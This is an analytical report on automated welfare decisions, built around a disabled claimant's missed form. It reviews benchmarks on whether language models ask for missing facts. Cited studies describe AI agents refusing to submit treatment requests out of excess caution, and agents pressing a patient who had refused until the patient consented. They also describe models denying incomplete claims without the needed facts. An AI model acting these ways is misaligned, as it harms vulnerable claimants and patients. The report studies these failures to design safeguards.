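Both designs measure uncertainty by entropy, which for a probability p is −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p). Entropy is 0 when the model is certain and 1 when p is 0.5. Mr A's case has p = 0.08 and an entropy of 0.40. If the authority intervened only at an entropy of 0.5 or more, which corresponds to probabilities from about 0.11 to 0.89, neither design would apply to him. After an unanswered call, p would rise to 0.13 and entropy to 0.56, so either would apply. Like a standard confidence cut-off, entropy treats both kinds of mistake as equally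 bad, so the authority would need a low threshold to protect people in his position.

The legal argument concerns indirect discrimination under the Equality Act, which occurs when a neutral rule puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage and the organisation can't justify it. The threshold is a neutral rule, but models tend to be less certain about groups poorly represented in their training data, so under abstention those people go through a slower process and depend more on which official they get. The organisation would have to show that abstention is a proportionate way of reducing errors, which is difficult if recalibrating the model, setting different thresholds for different groups or simply showing a warning would do less harm. Sargeant and colleagues consider a warning easier to defend because it leaves everyone in the same process and keeps the information in the prediction.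 They don't think either design is likely to be direct discrimination, because uncertainty has many causes and isn't a close enough stand-in for belonging to a group.

Their examples are consumer credit and the risk of reoffending, where the model predicts something that hasn't happened yet, so the official can't look up the answer either. Whether Mr A is still entitled is a present fact that an official can often establish by asking. Abstention could therefore help a disabled benefit claimant, as long as payment continues during the review and the official investigates. British law also lets organisations treat disabled people more favourably than others. The argument against abstention is much stronger where manual review only means a longer wait.

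Sargeant and colleagues doubt that warnings lead to better decisions. An official may accept the prediction despite the flag. They worry most that an official will see an uncertain prediction in the person's favour and override it to refuse. If officials do this more often to members of protected groups, the warning harms the people it should help. They rely on the study by Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, which they describe as evidence about lenders, although it concerned bail. The Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges use a reoffending score called COMPAS on condition that the report carried written warnings, but Sargeant and colleagues think these are unlikely to make judges much more sceptical. Flags also lose their effect if they appear on too many cases.

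### What the reviewer needs

Officials first need enough time to investigate each case. An official who handles 80 cases in a seven-and-a-half-hour day has less than six minutes for each. That is enough to read a file and agree with the system, but not to phone Mr A, try again later and write to his doctor. An authority should therefore send for review only as many cases as its staff can investigate, and keep payments going when a backlog builds up. According to The Point, the Australian government has set aside A$44 million, largely for human decision-makers. An Antipoverty Centre spokesperson said the extra staff would make no difference to people whose payments had been suspended by providers.

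The official also needs new information, and an authority can make it easier to find. The screen should show Mr A's request for phone calls and his diagnosis next to the missed deadline, and give the number of someone who knows him. It may also help to have officials record their own view before they see the recommendation. In a 2021 experiment with 199 people, Zana Buçinca and colleagues found that participants relied less on wrong advice when the design made them stop and think, such as by deciding before they saw the advice, than when the advice came with an explanation. However, participants liked the designs that made them stop and think less.

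Finally, the official must have the power to change the result. Australian officials needed a way to record that someone had no excuse and should still be paid. In *An update on the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025), DEWR promises that officials will consider each person's circumstances, including the risk of homelessness and any family violence, before reducing or cancelling a payment. That will work only if the software waits for their decision and continues the payment when they decide it should.

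## Do AI language models ask before they decide?

Some authorities are starting to use language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, on benefit claims. A model could read Mr A's file, identify what is missing and draft a question for him in seconds. *Learning When Not to Decide* (Afane, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Colorado's labour department has piloted AI tools that help staff decide unemployment claims, and that New Hampshire is testing one that collects fuller information when a claim starts. But the models these researchers tested decided most incomplete claims without asking for more information.

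### A test on unemployment claims

The researchers, from Stanford University, worked with the Colorado department and used its training guide, which lists the facts staff need for each kind of claim. They wrote 250 questions. In 56 per cent, they left out one to four facts that the decision depended on, so the right response was "inconclusive". For example, a worker who quits after a pay cut may qualify, depending partly on whether the cut was unreasonable and whether the worker objected to it.

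The team gave four AI systems (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3, GPT 5.2 and Google's NotebookLM) the same Colorado law and guidance. When given all the facts, the systems decided correctly in 84 to 90 per cent of cases. When facts were missing, they withheld a decision in only 15 per cent of cases on average. Claude Sonnet 4.5 declared the claimant ineligible in 94 of the 139 incomplete cases (68 per cent), although none of those cases contained a disqualifying fact.

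GPT 5.2 held back from deciding most often, in 30 per cent of incomplete cases and 70 per cent of those missing four facts. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and NotebookLM held back in only 7 per cent of the cases missing a single fact, which look most like complete ones.

The standard instructions called for a "clear determination", which probably made the systems less likely to withhold a decision. An authority in a hurry could easily write similar instructions. Companies have since released stronger models, which may do better.

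### Why a model answers instead of asking

Developers first train a language model to predict text, then adjust it by rewarding the replies they want. In *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely*, Zhang, Bao and colleagues (2026) blame the second stage for models answering without asking, because developers mostly score one reply at a time and reward direct answers. A question earns little reward because it only helps after the person has replied.

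Researchers took real requests to a commercial AI assistant and removed details such as the purpose or the budget. Seven models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, asked a question in fewer than 11 per cent of these vague cases. Larger models did not do consistently better.

Afane and colleagues point out that five well-known legal benchmarks, including LegalBench, supply every fact needed for the answer. A developer who relied on them would never find out that a model decides too early.

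The models' failure to ask seems to be partly a habit. In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Su and Cardie (2026) gave ten older models 1,000 general knowledge questions, more than half of them ambiguous, such as "Who played Annie?", which has a different answer for each film. Asked to judge whether a question was ambiguous, most models recognised 60 to 80 per cent of the ambiguous ones. Many also called clear questions ambiguous, so some of this apparent recognition was only a tendency to use that label. When asked the questions directly, the models nearly always answered. Even the Claude models, which asked for clarification most often, did so no more than about 5 per cent of the time.

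Giving the models relevant documents made them even less likely to ask. An authority would give a model the claimant's whole file, and a long file with one vital fact missing might also make the model less likely to ask.

### Noticing, asking and using the answer

To ask well, a model has to notice that a fact is missing, ask about the right fact and use the reply properly. An early test, *MediQ* (2024), gave models partial information about a simulated patient and let them ask for more or make a diagnosis. GPT-4 and Llama-3 struggled to gather what they needed. Afane and colleagues note that models did 11 per cent worse when told to ask questions than when they diagnosed at once, so more questions don't always improve decisions.

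*PSEBench* (Han, Young and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest recent measurements. Minnesota requires hospitals to report 29 kinds of serious event. The team generated 5,074 incident reports and left decisive facts out of 1,362 of them. At each turn, a model could either question a simulated records system or decide whether the hospital had to report the event. The table shows how six of the 15 models handled the incomplete reports. The score for the right fact, out of 100, falls if a model overlooks a missing fact or asks about something else.

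| Model | Asked at least one question | Score for asking about the right fact | Correct verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.6 per cent | 77.4 | 92.4 per cent |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 88.0 per cent | 77.6 | 89.9 per cent |
| GPT-5.5 | 84.0 per cent | 77.3 | 91.9 per cent |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 22.9 per cent | 71.6 | 67.9 per cent |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 86.3 per cent | 24.6 | 43.8 per cent |
| HuatuoGPT-o1 (70B), a medical model | 1.2 per cent | 56.6 | 42.2 per cent |

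Llama-3.1-8B asked nearly as often as the best models, but mostly about the wrong things. GPT-OSS-120B rarely asked, though its questions were usually relevant. An authority that counted only how often a model asks would prefer Llama to GPT-OSS-120B, even though Llama gave the wrong verdict more than half the time. All three medical models tested asked almost nothing. Han and colleagues suspect that medical training taught them to give a single confident reply, but didn't compare the models before and after that training.

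Counting only correct verdicts can also mislead. GPT-5.5 asked nothing in about 218 of the incomplete cases but gave the wrong verdict in only about 110, so it must have been right in at least 108 cases without the facts it needed. A benefits authority could not defend a refusal made without the necessary facts, even if the refusal turned out to be right.

The leading models asked far more often in this test than in Zhang and colleagues' test. The most likely reason is that Han and colleagues made asking one of two explicit actions and gave the models a written policy to check the facts against. If so, the same model might ask Mr A's doctor for a report in one authority's system and refuse Mr A in another's.

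Asking for more facts doesn't help when the policy is unclear. This was the problem in 257 of the reports, where the facts were complete and the model should have marked the case as uncertain for a human to settle. GPT-5.5 did this in 66.5 per cent of them and the older GPT-5 in only 7.8 per cent.

A model that obtains more information may still fail to use it correctly. *χ-Bench* (Chen, Metelski and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents, which are models that can operate software, on 75 simulated tasks from American health insurance and patient care. The agents had a handbook of 1,290 documents, and some tasks required them to gather more evidence. The best of 30 combinations of model and software completed 28 per cent of the tasks. Agents often had the relevant evidence but misapplied the criteria, and skipped steps accounted for 18.7 per cent of failures.

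In one trial, an agent acting for the doctor dealt with another acting for the insurer. Five cases required a conversation between the two sides' doctors. The agents requested none of these conversations but held two that were not required. The scoring is strict, since failing one check fails the whole task, and the researchers had no strong human result for comparison.

### Making a model ask more often

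The easiest method is to tell the model to hold off on deciding when facts are missing. Afane and colleagues wrote detailed instructions for this and compared them with their own method, SPEC.

| System | Held back when facts were missing | Correct when facts were complete |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, standard instructions | 8 per cent | 84 per cent |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, told to hold back | 44 per cent | 90 per cent |
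| GPT 5.2, standard instructions | 30 per cent | 85 per cent |
| GPT 5.2, told to hold back | 90 per cent | 68 per cent |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 with SPEC | 89 per cent | 89 per cent |

With the new instructions, GPT 5.2 became too cautious and failed to settle many cases that it had enough information to decide. Claude Sonnet 4.5 got better at both, but still decided more than half of the incomplete cases. SPEC did better by splitting the work into steps:

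1. The system finds the relevant passages of law and guidance.
2. One copy of the model turns them into a checklist of the facts the decision needs, without judging the case.
3. A second copy compares the checklist with the claim. It quotes the passage that satisfies each item or marks the item as unaddressed.
4. A third copy reviews those findings and decides whether any gap could change the outcome.
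5. If there is such a gap, the system answers "inconclusive" and names the missing fact. Otherwise it gives a decision.

When the researchers removed the separate reviewer by merging steps 3 and 4, the system held back in only 70 per cent of incomplete cases. SPEC accepts what a claimant has stated unless something contradicts it, and it does not treat silence on a point as evidence either way. Both rules would help someone like Mr A. But SPEC still decided 11 per cent of the incomplete cases. The researchers made those cases by deleting facts from complete ones, whereas real files also contain vague or conflicting accounts, which may be harder to spot than missing facts.

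Training can make a model ask for missing details more reliably than a simple instruction can. Zhang and colleagues had a strong model, which could see the missing details, propose several questions at each point in a conversation, and a simulated user answered them. The researchers scored each question by how many details it recovered at once and how good the final answer could become, with a penalty for long conversations. They then trained another model, Qwen3.5-27B, to favour the higher-scoring questions. After training, it asked questions in 88 to 91 per cent of vague cases, up from about 2 per cent, and in only 5 per cent of complete ones. A simple instruction to ask had raised the rate in vague cases to between 38 and 47 per cent, but the model then also asked questions in 43 per cent of complete cases.

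Suppose 10,000 people make claims, 2,000 of the claims lack a necessary fact, and the models ask questions at the rates found for the vaguest requests. The instructed model would question about 940 of the 2,000 people it should ask and about 3,420 of the 8,000 it has no need to ask. The trained model would question about 1,820 of the first group and 420 of the second. These rates come from everyday requests, not benefit claims, and the trained model did less well on unfamiliar material. On a separate set of ambiguous questions, it asked in only 16 per cent of cases.

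### Questions that tire or pressure people

An extra question that takes a healthy user a few seconds may lead someone with chronic fatigue, pain or severe depression to abandon a claim halfway. The authority may then treat the unfinished claim as a failure to respond.

Some newer tests score models on how they ask questions. The scoring guide for *PatientAgentBench* (2026) deducts marks when an assistant regularly asks several questions at once that it should ask one at a time. *PLawBench* (2026), a test built on legal consultations, penalises a model for delaying questions about critical facts by dwelling on the client's feelings. Under *A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning* (2026), useful but non-essential questions can't make up for missing an essential one. A benefits authority would need all three rules, because a claimant who tires after four questions should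 already have answered the essential one.

Persistence can do harm too. Chen and colleagues recorded 337 failures in which an agent kept rewording its offer of a care programme until a patient who had refused said yes. An agent that keeps pressing Mr A for permission to contact his doctor might get his consent the same way. Agents can also check too much. With part of the handbook available, some checked exhaustively and then refused to submit a treatment request when uncertain, which would leave a patient waiting.

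Zhang and colleagues warn that a model trained to ask could collect personal information it doesn't need. They recommend limiting what a model may ask, checking its questions on sensitive subjects and giving people a clear way to decline.

### When the model doesn't know who is asking

*Safe for Whom?* (Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues, 2025) tested health and money advice from GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Another model rated the safety of the replies on a seven-point scale. For highly vulnerable people, the average rating fell from 5 to 3 when the rating model was given their circumstances. Adding to the questions the details that people said they would volunteer did not close the gap, so a system that waits for vulnerable people to volunteer information will probably miss something important.

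Asking a few well-chosen questions can recover much of what is missing. Wu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Personalized Safety in LLMs*, built 14,000 scenarios and tested six older models with and without a profile of up to ten facts, such as age, health and history of self-harm. The full profile raised the average safety score from 2.8 to 4.0 out of 5, an increase of 43.2 per cent. Their method determines in advance which facts matter most for each kind of request, asks for those first, and stops when it estimates that it has enough information. It raised scores by up to 31.6 per cent with an average of 2.7 questions.

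HealthBench, the best-known medical test, also gives models credit for asking follow-up questions when information is missing. OpenAI published it in 2025, and it contains 5,000 conversations and 48,562 scoring criteria written by 262 doctors, according to *Linking Knowledge to Care* (2026). In the *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026), an instruction to identify important gaps and ask focused questions raised the scores of all four models tried on a professional version of the test. But these tests concern advice, which a person can ignore, unlike a decision to stop Mr A's payment.

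### What nobody has tested on disabled claimants

Nobody appears to have published a test of whether language models ask for missing facts before deciding a disabled person's claim. The closest is a study of Polish disability boards by Wodziński, Wodzińska and colleagues (2026), *Language Models Reproduce Human Reductionist Bias and Decision Inconsistency*. They gave fictional descriptions of people with conditions such as autism and ADHD to 35 doctors and psychologists and to seven models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, and asked whether each person needed long-term care or help from someone else. The only possible answers were yes and no, so the study couldn't show whether a model would have asked for more information.

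The models granted support about as often as the doctors and less often than the psychologists. Most models and doctors took "basic life needs" to mean things like eating, washing and dressing, whereas most psychologists included communication and social needs. Even if it could ask questions, a model that interprets the rule narrowly probably wouldn't ask the right one, and might ask Mr A whether he can dress himself but not whether he can open a letter.

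The models also scored far higher than the experts on a questionnaire about willingness to admit error, but their scores were unrelated to how consistent their decisions were. An authority therefore shouldn't take a model's modest language as a sign that it will stop and check.

Other projects work on the claimant's side. *BABA-Bench* (2026) tests agents that act for patients, for example by finding out which plan will pay for a walker. *PeerCoPilot* (2025) describes a tool for American mental health organisations in which a model suggests follow-up questions for a support worker to ask. The model also extracts facts such as income and savings, and the tool then uses fixed formulas to assess whether the person qualifies for benefits. The model therefore does not decide eligibility, but a wrong or missing fact would still produce a wrong result.

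The tests by Zhang and Han also relied on simulated sources that answered any well-aimed question. Real claimants may misunderstand, give half an answer, become distressed or not reply. Nobody appears to have measured how a model that decides benefit claims treats a disabled person who does any of these things. Mr A's case depends on this, because he might leave the model's question unanswered, as he did the form.

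## How can an organisation build the duty into a system and check that it works?

Before the software goes live, the authority should decide what happens if Mr A ignores a model's question as he ignored the form. The seven-step procedure below sets this out. No authority appears to use all of it, but several have tried parts.

### Seven steps before an adverse decision

1. Check that the law lets software make this decision. If the rule depends on something like "good reason", an official must make the final decision.
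2. Search the authority's own records for the missing fact and for anything that explains the silence. If the records show that the person qualifies, renew the award and stop here.
3. Look for fixed triggers: an appointee, a recorded adjustment, a recent hospital stay, any mention of self-harm, or a severe mental illness together with a missed deadline. An official should see a mention of self-harm the same day.
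4. Ask for the missing fact in the format the person needs. If the file records no preference, try two different methods. If there is an appointee, ask them.
5. Hold the person's present position from the day the deadline passes, for up to 28 days at first.
6. If the question is still unanswered and there is a trigger, or if step 1 calls for judgement, pass the case to an official who can look further, extend the hold and decide differently.
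7. Record in writing what evidence the authority did not seek, and why. The software should not issue an adverse decision while this field is empty.

Everyone gets the records check, the question and the hold. The system may then automatically suspend the award of anyone with no trigger, if the law allows that.

Step 1 protects people only as far as the law does. The Commonwealth Ombudsman tells agencies to look for signs of discretion, such as the word "may" or a "fit and proper person" test. But a legislature can allow software to make such judgements. A 2026 bill on Australia's National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS), which funds support for disabled people, permits computers to make "evaluative determinations", according to iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making*.

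A program can look up the triggers in step 3, whereas most of the five triggers that MM and DM proposed needed someone's judgement. But a program can only find what somebody has recorded. Universal Credit's online journal now shows staff one banner for accessibility and another for additional support needs. In evidence published by UK Parliament, the welfare adviser Daphne Hall welcomed both, but said that only DWP staff can fill in the support banner and that she wasn't convinced they actively ask.

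The wording of the question matters in step 4. The Ombudsman warns that narrow questions or labels can lead an agency to decide without realising that it needs more information. The form in the *Kerr* case had that fault.

Step 7 follows Harrington's recommendation on medical evidence. JUSTICE goes further, proposing that assessors and decision-makers be required to request evidence whenever they reasonably need it, or when a claimant with a mental health condition needs this as an adjustment. The weakness of a written reason is that staff can paste in the same sentence every time.

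### Mr A's case

The rule on late forms makes an exception for people who have a good reason, so software can't make the final decision about Mr A. On the day after the deadline, the records check finds his diagnosis, his request for phone calls and a record that the authority posted the form. His case meets two triggers, a recorded adjustment and a severe mental illness with a missed deadline, and his payment continues.

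An official phones on the second day and again on the fifth, at a different time, but nobody answers. Mr A has already agreed that the authority may contact his doctor, so the official writes to the surgery. JUSTICE reports that Maximus, which carried out assessments for DWP, told MPs it received replies to 82 per cent of such requests within 20 days. If that is still true, a 28-day hold gives most doctors time to reply.

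Suppose the doctor replies on day 19 that Mr A is in hospital and still ill. The official renews the award and arranges for the next review to start with a phone call.

If no reply comes, the official extends the hold, tries anyone Mr A has named as a contact and arranges a visit. If those attempts also fail by the final limit, the official may suspend the award, but must first record which sources nobody tried. The official also asks social services or the police to check on him.

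### Parts that authorities have tried

The longest trial of similar safeguards is at Revenue NSW, which collects fines in New South Wales. The agency can issue a garnishee order, which makes a bank hand over money from a debtor's account. According to the NSW Government, it issues one only after several attempts to contact the person. The NSW Ombudsman's *Revenue NSW case study* reports that the agency began leaving a minimum amount in each account in August 2016 (A$523.10 when the case study appeared). In September 2018 the agency introduced a machine-learning model to identify vulnerable people and exclude them from garnishee orders. Staff also began to review orders before the agency issued them.

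The human review was weak. FST Media quotes the Ombudsman's finding that the reviewer approved the orders without considering the individual files if all the "traffic lights" on a summary were green. IDM's *NSW Automated Debt Recovery System Failed Legal Standards* reports that the system also did not fully record the decision-making between March 2019 and March 2022, even though it included a human review by then.

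The model also seems to have got worse. According to Cyber Daily, the state's auditor found that it was 83 per cent accurate in April 2025, compared with a reported 97 per cent in July 2021, and that the agency had set no accuracy target. Accuracy is a poor measure here, because a model that flags nobody can still score highly. Measuring the share of vulnerable people that the model finds would be more useful.

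DWP has tried pausing decisions and escalating them, through the case conferences it introduced after Errol Graham's death. CPAG's *Holes in the safety net* says that a conference can include people from outside the department, and that if it finds no alternative to stopping the benefit, a senior official considers telling a body such as social services.

Few cases reached that stage at first. Owen_Stevens (2021), a CPAG adviser, posted DWP figures showing that in about the first year its visiting team made 34 referrals after failed visits to ESA claimants, one for a Universal Credit claimant and none for Personal Independence Payment claimants. The pandemic probably reduced visits, so these figures may not show how the process works now.

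A minister said in Parallel Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026) that DWP also checks the quality of each sanction referral before sending it to a decision-maker. The answer did not include figures on how many referrals the check stops.

### Measuring whether it works

| Measure | Definition |
|---|---|
| Avoidable reversals | Adverse decisions overturned on evidence that the authority held or could have obtained earlier, divided by all adverse decisions |
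| Request rate | Cases in which the authority asked for missing evidence, divided by all cases heading for an adverse decision; reported separately for disabled people |
| Reply rate | People who replied before the hold ended, divided by people asked; reported separately for disabled people |
| Time on hold | Days from the start of the hold to the decision; reported as the median and the 90th percentile |
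| Changed on escalation | Escalated cases in which the official departed from the result the software proposed, divided by all escalated cases |

An authority that counts only successful appeals will underestimate how often it makes avoidable errors. Suppose it makes 10,000 adverse decisions and 500 people appeal. Tribunals overturn 300 decisions, 240 of them on evidence that the authority could have had earlier. Those 240 are 2.4 per cent of all the decisions. The authority then investigates a random 400 of the 9,500 unchallenged decisions and finds that 32, or 8 per cent, were wrong for the same reason. That suggests about 760 such errors among the 9,500. Adding the 240 gives about 1,000, so the true rate is nearer 10 per cent, though with a sample of 400 it could plausibly be between 7.5 and 12.5 per cent.

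Request and reply rates help to locate a fault. If the authority asks disabled and non-disabled claimants equally often but disabled people reply much less often, the method of contact is probably the problem. Accessibility Standards Canada's standard *Accessible and Equitable Artificial Intelligence Systems* (CAN-ASC-6.2, 2025) tells organisations to report a system's performance separately for disabled people.

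Averages can hide long holds. If 85 out of 100 people wait 10 days and 15 wait 200, the median is 10 days and the mean about 39, but the 90th percentile is 200. The authority should also report separately on people who have no income while they wait.

On the last measure, a rate near zero could mean that officials approve whatever the software proposes, as in New South Wales, or that the triggers pick out too many straightforward cases. A very high rate suggests that the software's rule is wrong. Staff workload also affects the rate. In data from homelessness services in St Louis, Pokharel and colleagues found that caseworkers overrode the standard rule more often when places had just opened up and less often when services were congested. The authority should therefore publish the rate alongside the size of the backlog.

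DWP is still some way from measures like these. At a September hearing recorded in the Work and Pensions Committee's *Safeguarding and culture at DWP* (2026), the chair said most of the department's metrics covered inputs such as training. DWP's chief medical adviser, Gail Allsopp, reported that 1.3 million health assessments had produced about 1,500 serious safeguarding concerns and 991 referrals to local authorities. But DWP still had to build systems to track such cases outside health assessments. The figures also count only what staff noticed, so DWP can't tell from them how many people staff missed.

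Deaths are also an unreliable guide. An official told the committee that there are about 36,000 inquests a year and that coroners had asked DWP for evidence in 12 inquests the previous year. He took this as a sign that DWP was seldom involved, but coroners don't report deaths to DWP automatically, and a coroner may not know that a benefit had stopped.

### Planted cases

The Ombudsman recommends "known outcome" tests, led by the policy owner, meaning the team responsible for what the rule is supposed to achieve. The team writes invented files, decides the right response to each one, and runs them through a copy of the system. For this duty the files might include:

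- someone who asked for phone calls but received a form by post (the system should arrange a call and keep paying)
- someone whose reply is in a scanned letter that nobody has read (the system should not treat them as silent)
- someone who mentions self-harm in a misspelled message (an official should see it that day)
- someone who gives a good reason over the phone (the payment should continue, which shows whether the software can use the answer)
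- someone whom reliable records show to have died (the payment should stop without further questions).

The last file catches a system that passes the other tests by holding every case. Writing files in pairs that differ only in the planted fact also helps, because a system that treats both the same way has missed the fact.

If 300 planted files all pass, the authority can be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate on similar files is below about 1 per cent, but it will have learned nothing about kinds of case that nobody thought to include. A much larger test has the same limit. In *AllotNet*, Nowak (2026) built a model of how people think humanitarian aid should be shared out. The model passed all 16 checks on 5.6 million invented sessions whose answers he had fixed in advance, but Nowak notes that he has not yet trained it on real data.

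An authority can also plant test files in officials' queues, as long as staff know about the practice. A reviewer who approves a test file containing an obvious unread hospital letter probably isn't reading the real ones either.

### Retesting when the law changes

The Ombudsman advises agencies to test after every modification and to link each rule in the software to the section of the Act it comes from. When Parliament amends a section, staff can then search for every rule that depends on it. If they can't update a rule in time, they can switch off that part of the software and have trained officials decide by hand. The system may also need to keep the old version of the rule for backdated decisions.

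When a rule is amended, the policy team should write new planted files before anyone changes the code, and run them on the old software first. At least one should fail. If none does, either the amendment makes no practical difference or the files don't test it. When Australia changed "must" to "may" in its rules on cancelling payments, one file about someone with no excuse but a strong case for keeping the benefit would have exposed the fault.

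### The workload at 600,000 claims a year

The table estimates the work for a scheme the size of the sickness benefit in MM and DM's case, using invented costs. A case that reaches an official takes 45 minutes on average: 20 for calls and notes, 15 for a review, and 10 for visits, because one case in ten needs a 100-minute visit. An official spends 1,500 hours a year on cases and costs £45,000. Each person receives £400 during the four-week hold, and 60 per cent turn out not to qualify. Payments to the other 40 per cent aren't an extra cost, because the authority owed them the money anyway.

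| Share of claims that reach an official | Cases a year | Officials needed | Staff cost | Paid to people who don't qualify | On hold at any time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 per cent | 12,000 | 6 | £0.27 million | £2.9 million | 920 |
| 5 per cent | 30,000 | 15 | £0.68 million | £7.2 million | 2,300 |
| 10 per cent | 60,000 | 30 | £1.35 million | £14.4 million | 4,600 |
| 20 per cent | 120,000 | 60 | £2.7 million | £28.8 million | 9,200 |
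| 30 per cent | 180,000 | 90 | £4.05 million | £43.2 million | 13,800 |

On these assumptions the hold costs more than ten times as much as the staff, so the best way to save money is to get answers sooner. At the 10 per cent rate, halving the hold would save £7.2 million, enough to employ another 160 officials. Doctors' reply times limit how much the authority can shorten the hold.

Too few staff would quickly lengthen the hold. With 25 officials instead of 30, the authority could handle only 50,000 of the 60,000 cases. After a year it would be 10,000 cases behind, and each new case would wait more than ten weeks for an official.

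The highest row is plausible given how often DWP was already requesting evidence in 2013, although sending a standard request takes far less time than phoning someone. A rule with a good-reason exception could move a scheme towards that row, because an official would have to consider every case where the person hadn't replied.

### Who pays

The authority pays for the officials and the holds, but others pay much of the cost of a wrongful stop. A council may have to house someone who has been evicted, and a hospital may have to treat them. A benefits department that looks only at its own budget will therefore check too little. DEWR announced that Australia funded its extra decision-makers through the government's mid-year budget update. This avoids making one department pay for the whole safeguard.

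Some of the work also falls to doctors. If a quarter of the cases in the 10 per cent row need a letter to a doctor and each reply takes 15 minutes, doctors will spend 3,750 hours a year replying. If the authority doesn't pay for that time, replies will probably be late.

### Contracts with suppliers

An authority that buys its software has to put the duty in the contract, because it remains responsible for the decisions. The Canadian standard has the most specific published terms. Under that standard, neutral experts should verify that a system meets accessibility and equity criteria before an organisation buys it, and disabled people should be paid to test it before use. The contract must also allow the organisation to halt or end the contract if the system malfunctions or no longer meets those criteria.

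To support the duty to seek information, the contract should also let the authority and its auditors see the system's rules and training data, which would have helped South Wales Police in the *Bridges* case. When the law changes, the supplier should update the affected rules by the day the change takes effect. The authority should be able to switch off one rule without shutting down the whole system, and should own the logs even after the contract ends. The supplier's fee should not rise with the number of claims closed.

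Officials must also be able to override any result. In November 2025 Australia made it compulsory to use a tool that turns assessors' findings about older people into a level of care funding. Assessors couldn't override it, and a Senate inquiry heard that the health department had received 834 requests for internal review, iTnews reported. According to Kate Chaney MP's *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026*, a later fix allows a result to be changed only when it is "clearly incorrect".

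The claimant also needs to know whether they can appeal against the official's replacement decision. The Office of Parliamentary Counsel's *Instructor Guidance Note—Automated decision making* (2026) advises agencies to consider this when they ask for a law that allows such replacements.

### What auditors can check from logs

The Ombudsman's checklist calls for an audit trail that users can't alter. It should show who created or changed a record, when they did it, what they changed and who made the final decision. It should also link each key decision point to the legislation.

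With logs like that, an auditor can check whether the hold began when the deadline passed, whether staff used the person's preferred method of contact, and which version of the rule applied that day. If the log stores the software's proposed result before the official opens the case, the auditor can calculate how often officials changed it. Forty approvals within two minutes would suggest that nobody read the files. A search for identical sentences would show whether staff were treating step 7 as a formality.

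Auditors also need a standard to compare the results with. iTnews' *Revenue NSW directed to document its AI risk* reports that, after an audit, the New South Wales auditor told Revenue NSW to keep a current risk assessment for each AI tool and document how accurate the tool should be. Logs can't show whether someone who never replied was ill, so auditors still need the random sample of unchallenged decisions.

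### Who would make authorities do this

Most of the published guidance is optional. The Ombudsman says its checklist is not mandatory, and Chaney (2026), in *Fairer and Faster Government Decisions*, considers it unclear whether any Australian agency follows the guide. The Canadian standard is also optional, and there appears to be no published evaluation of an authority using it in benefit decisions. The standard offers an alternative to an AI decision only to people who request one, and Mr A might never ask.

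In Britain, regulations in force since 12 May 2026 require the Information Commissioner to prepare a code of practice on AI and automated decisions, according to Burges Salmon's *Automated decision making ICO consults on new guidance following DUAA reforms* (2026). In its five-year safeguarding plan, DWP promises stronger escalation routes and a published policy framework by the end of the plan's first year (Parallel Parliament, 2025). Both are too recent to have changed how software treats a missing form.

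Australia is closest to binding rules. Its Attorney-General is leading work on a framework for automated decisions, and Chaney, an independent MP, introduced her own bill on 7 September 2026. OPAX's *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (2026) lists it as before parliament, with no votes recorded. The bill would require risk assessments, a public register of systems and human override for high-risk uses, and let the Ombudsman audit them. But the safeguards in Chaney's policy paper don't include a search for missing facts or a pause before payments are stopped. An agency could follow them all and still stop Mr A's money the day after the deadline, provided an official had checked the result.
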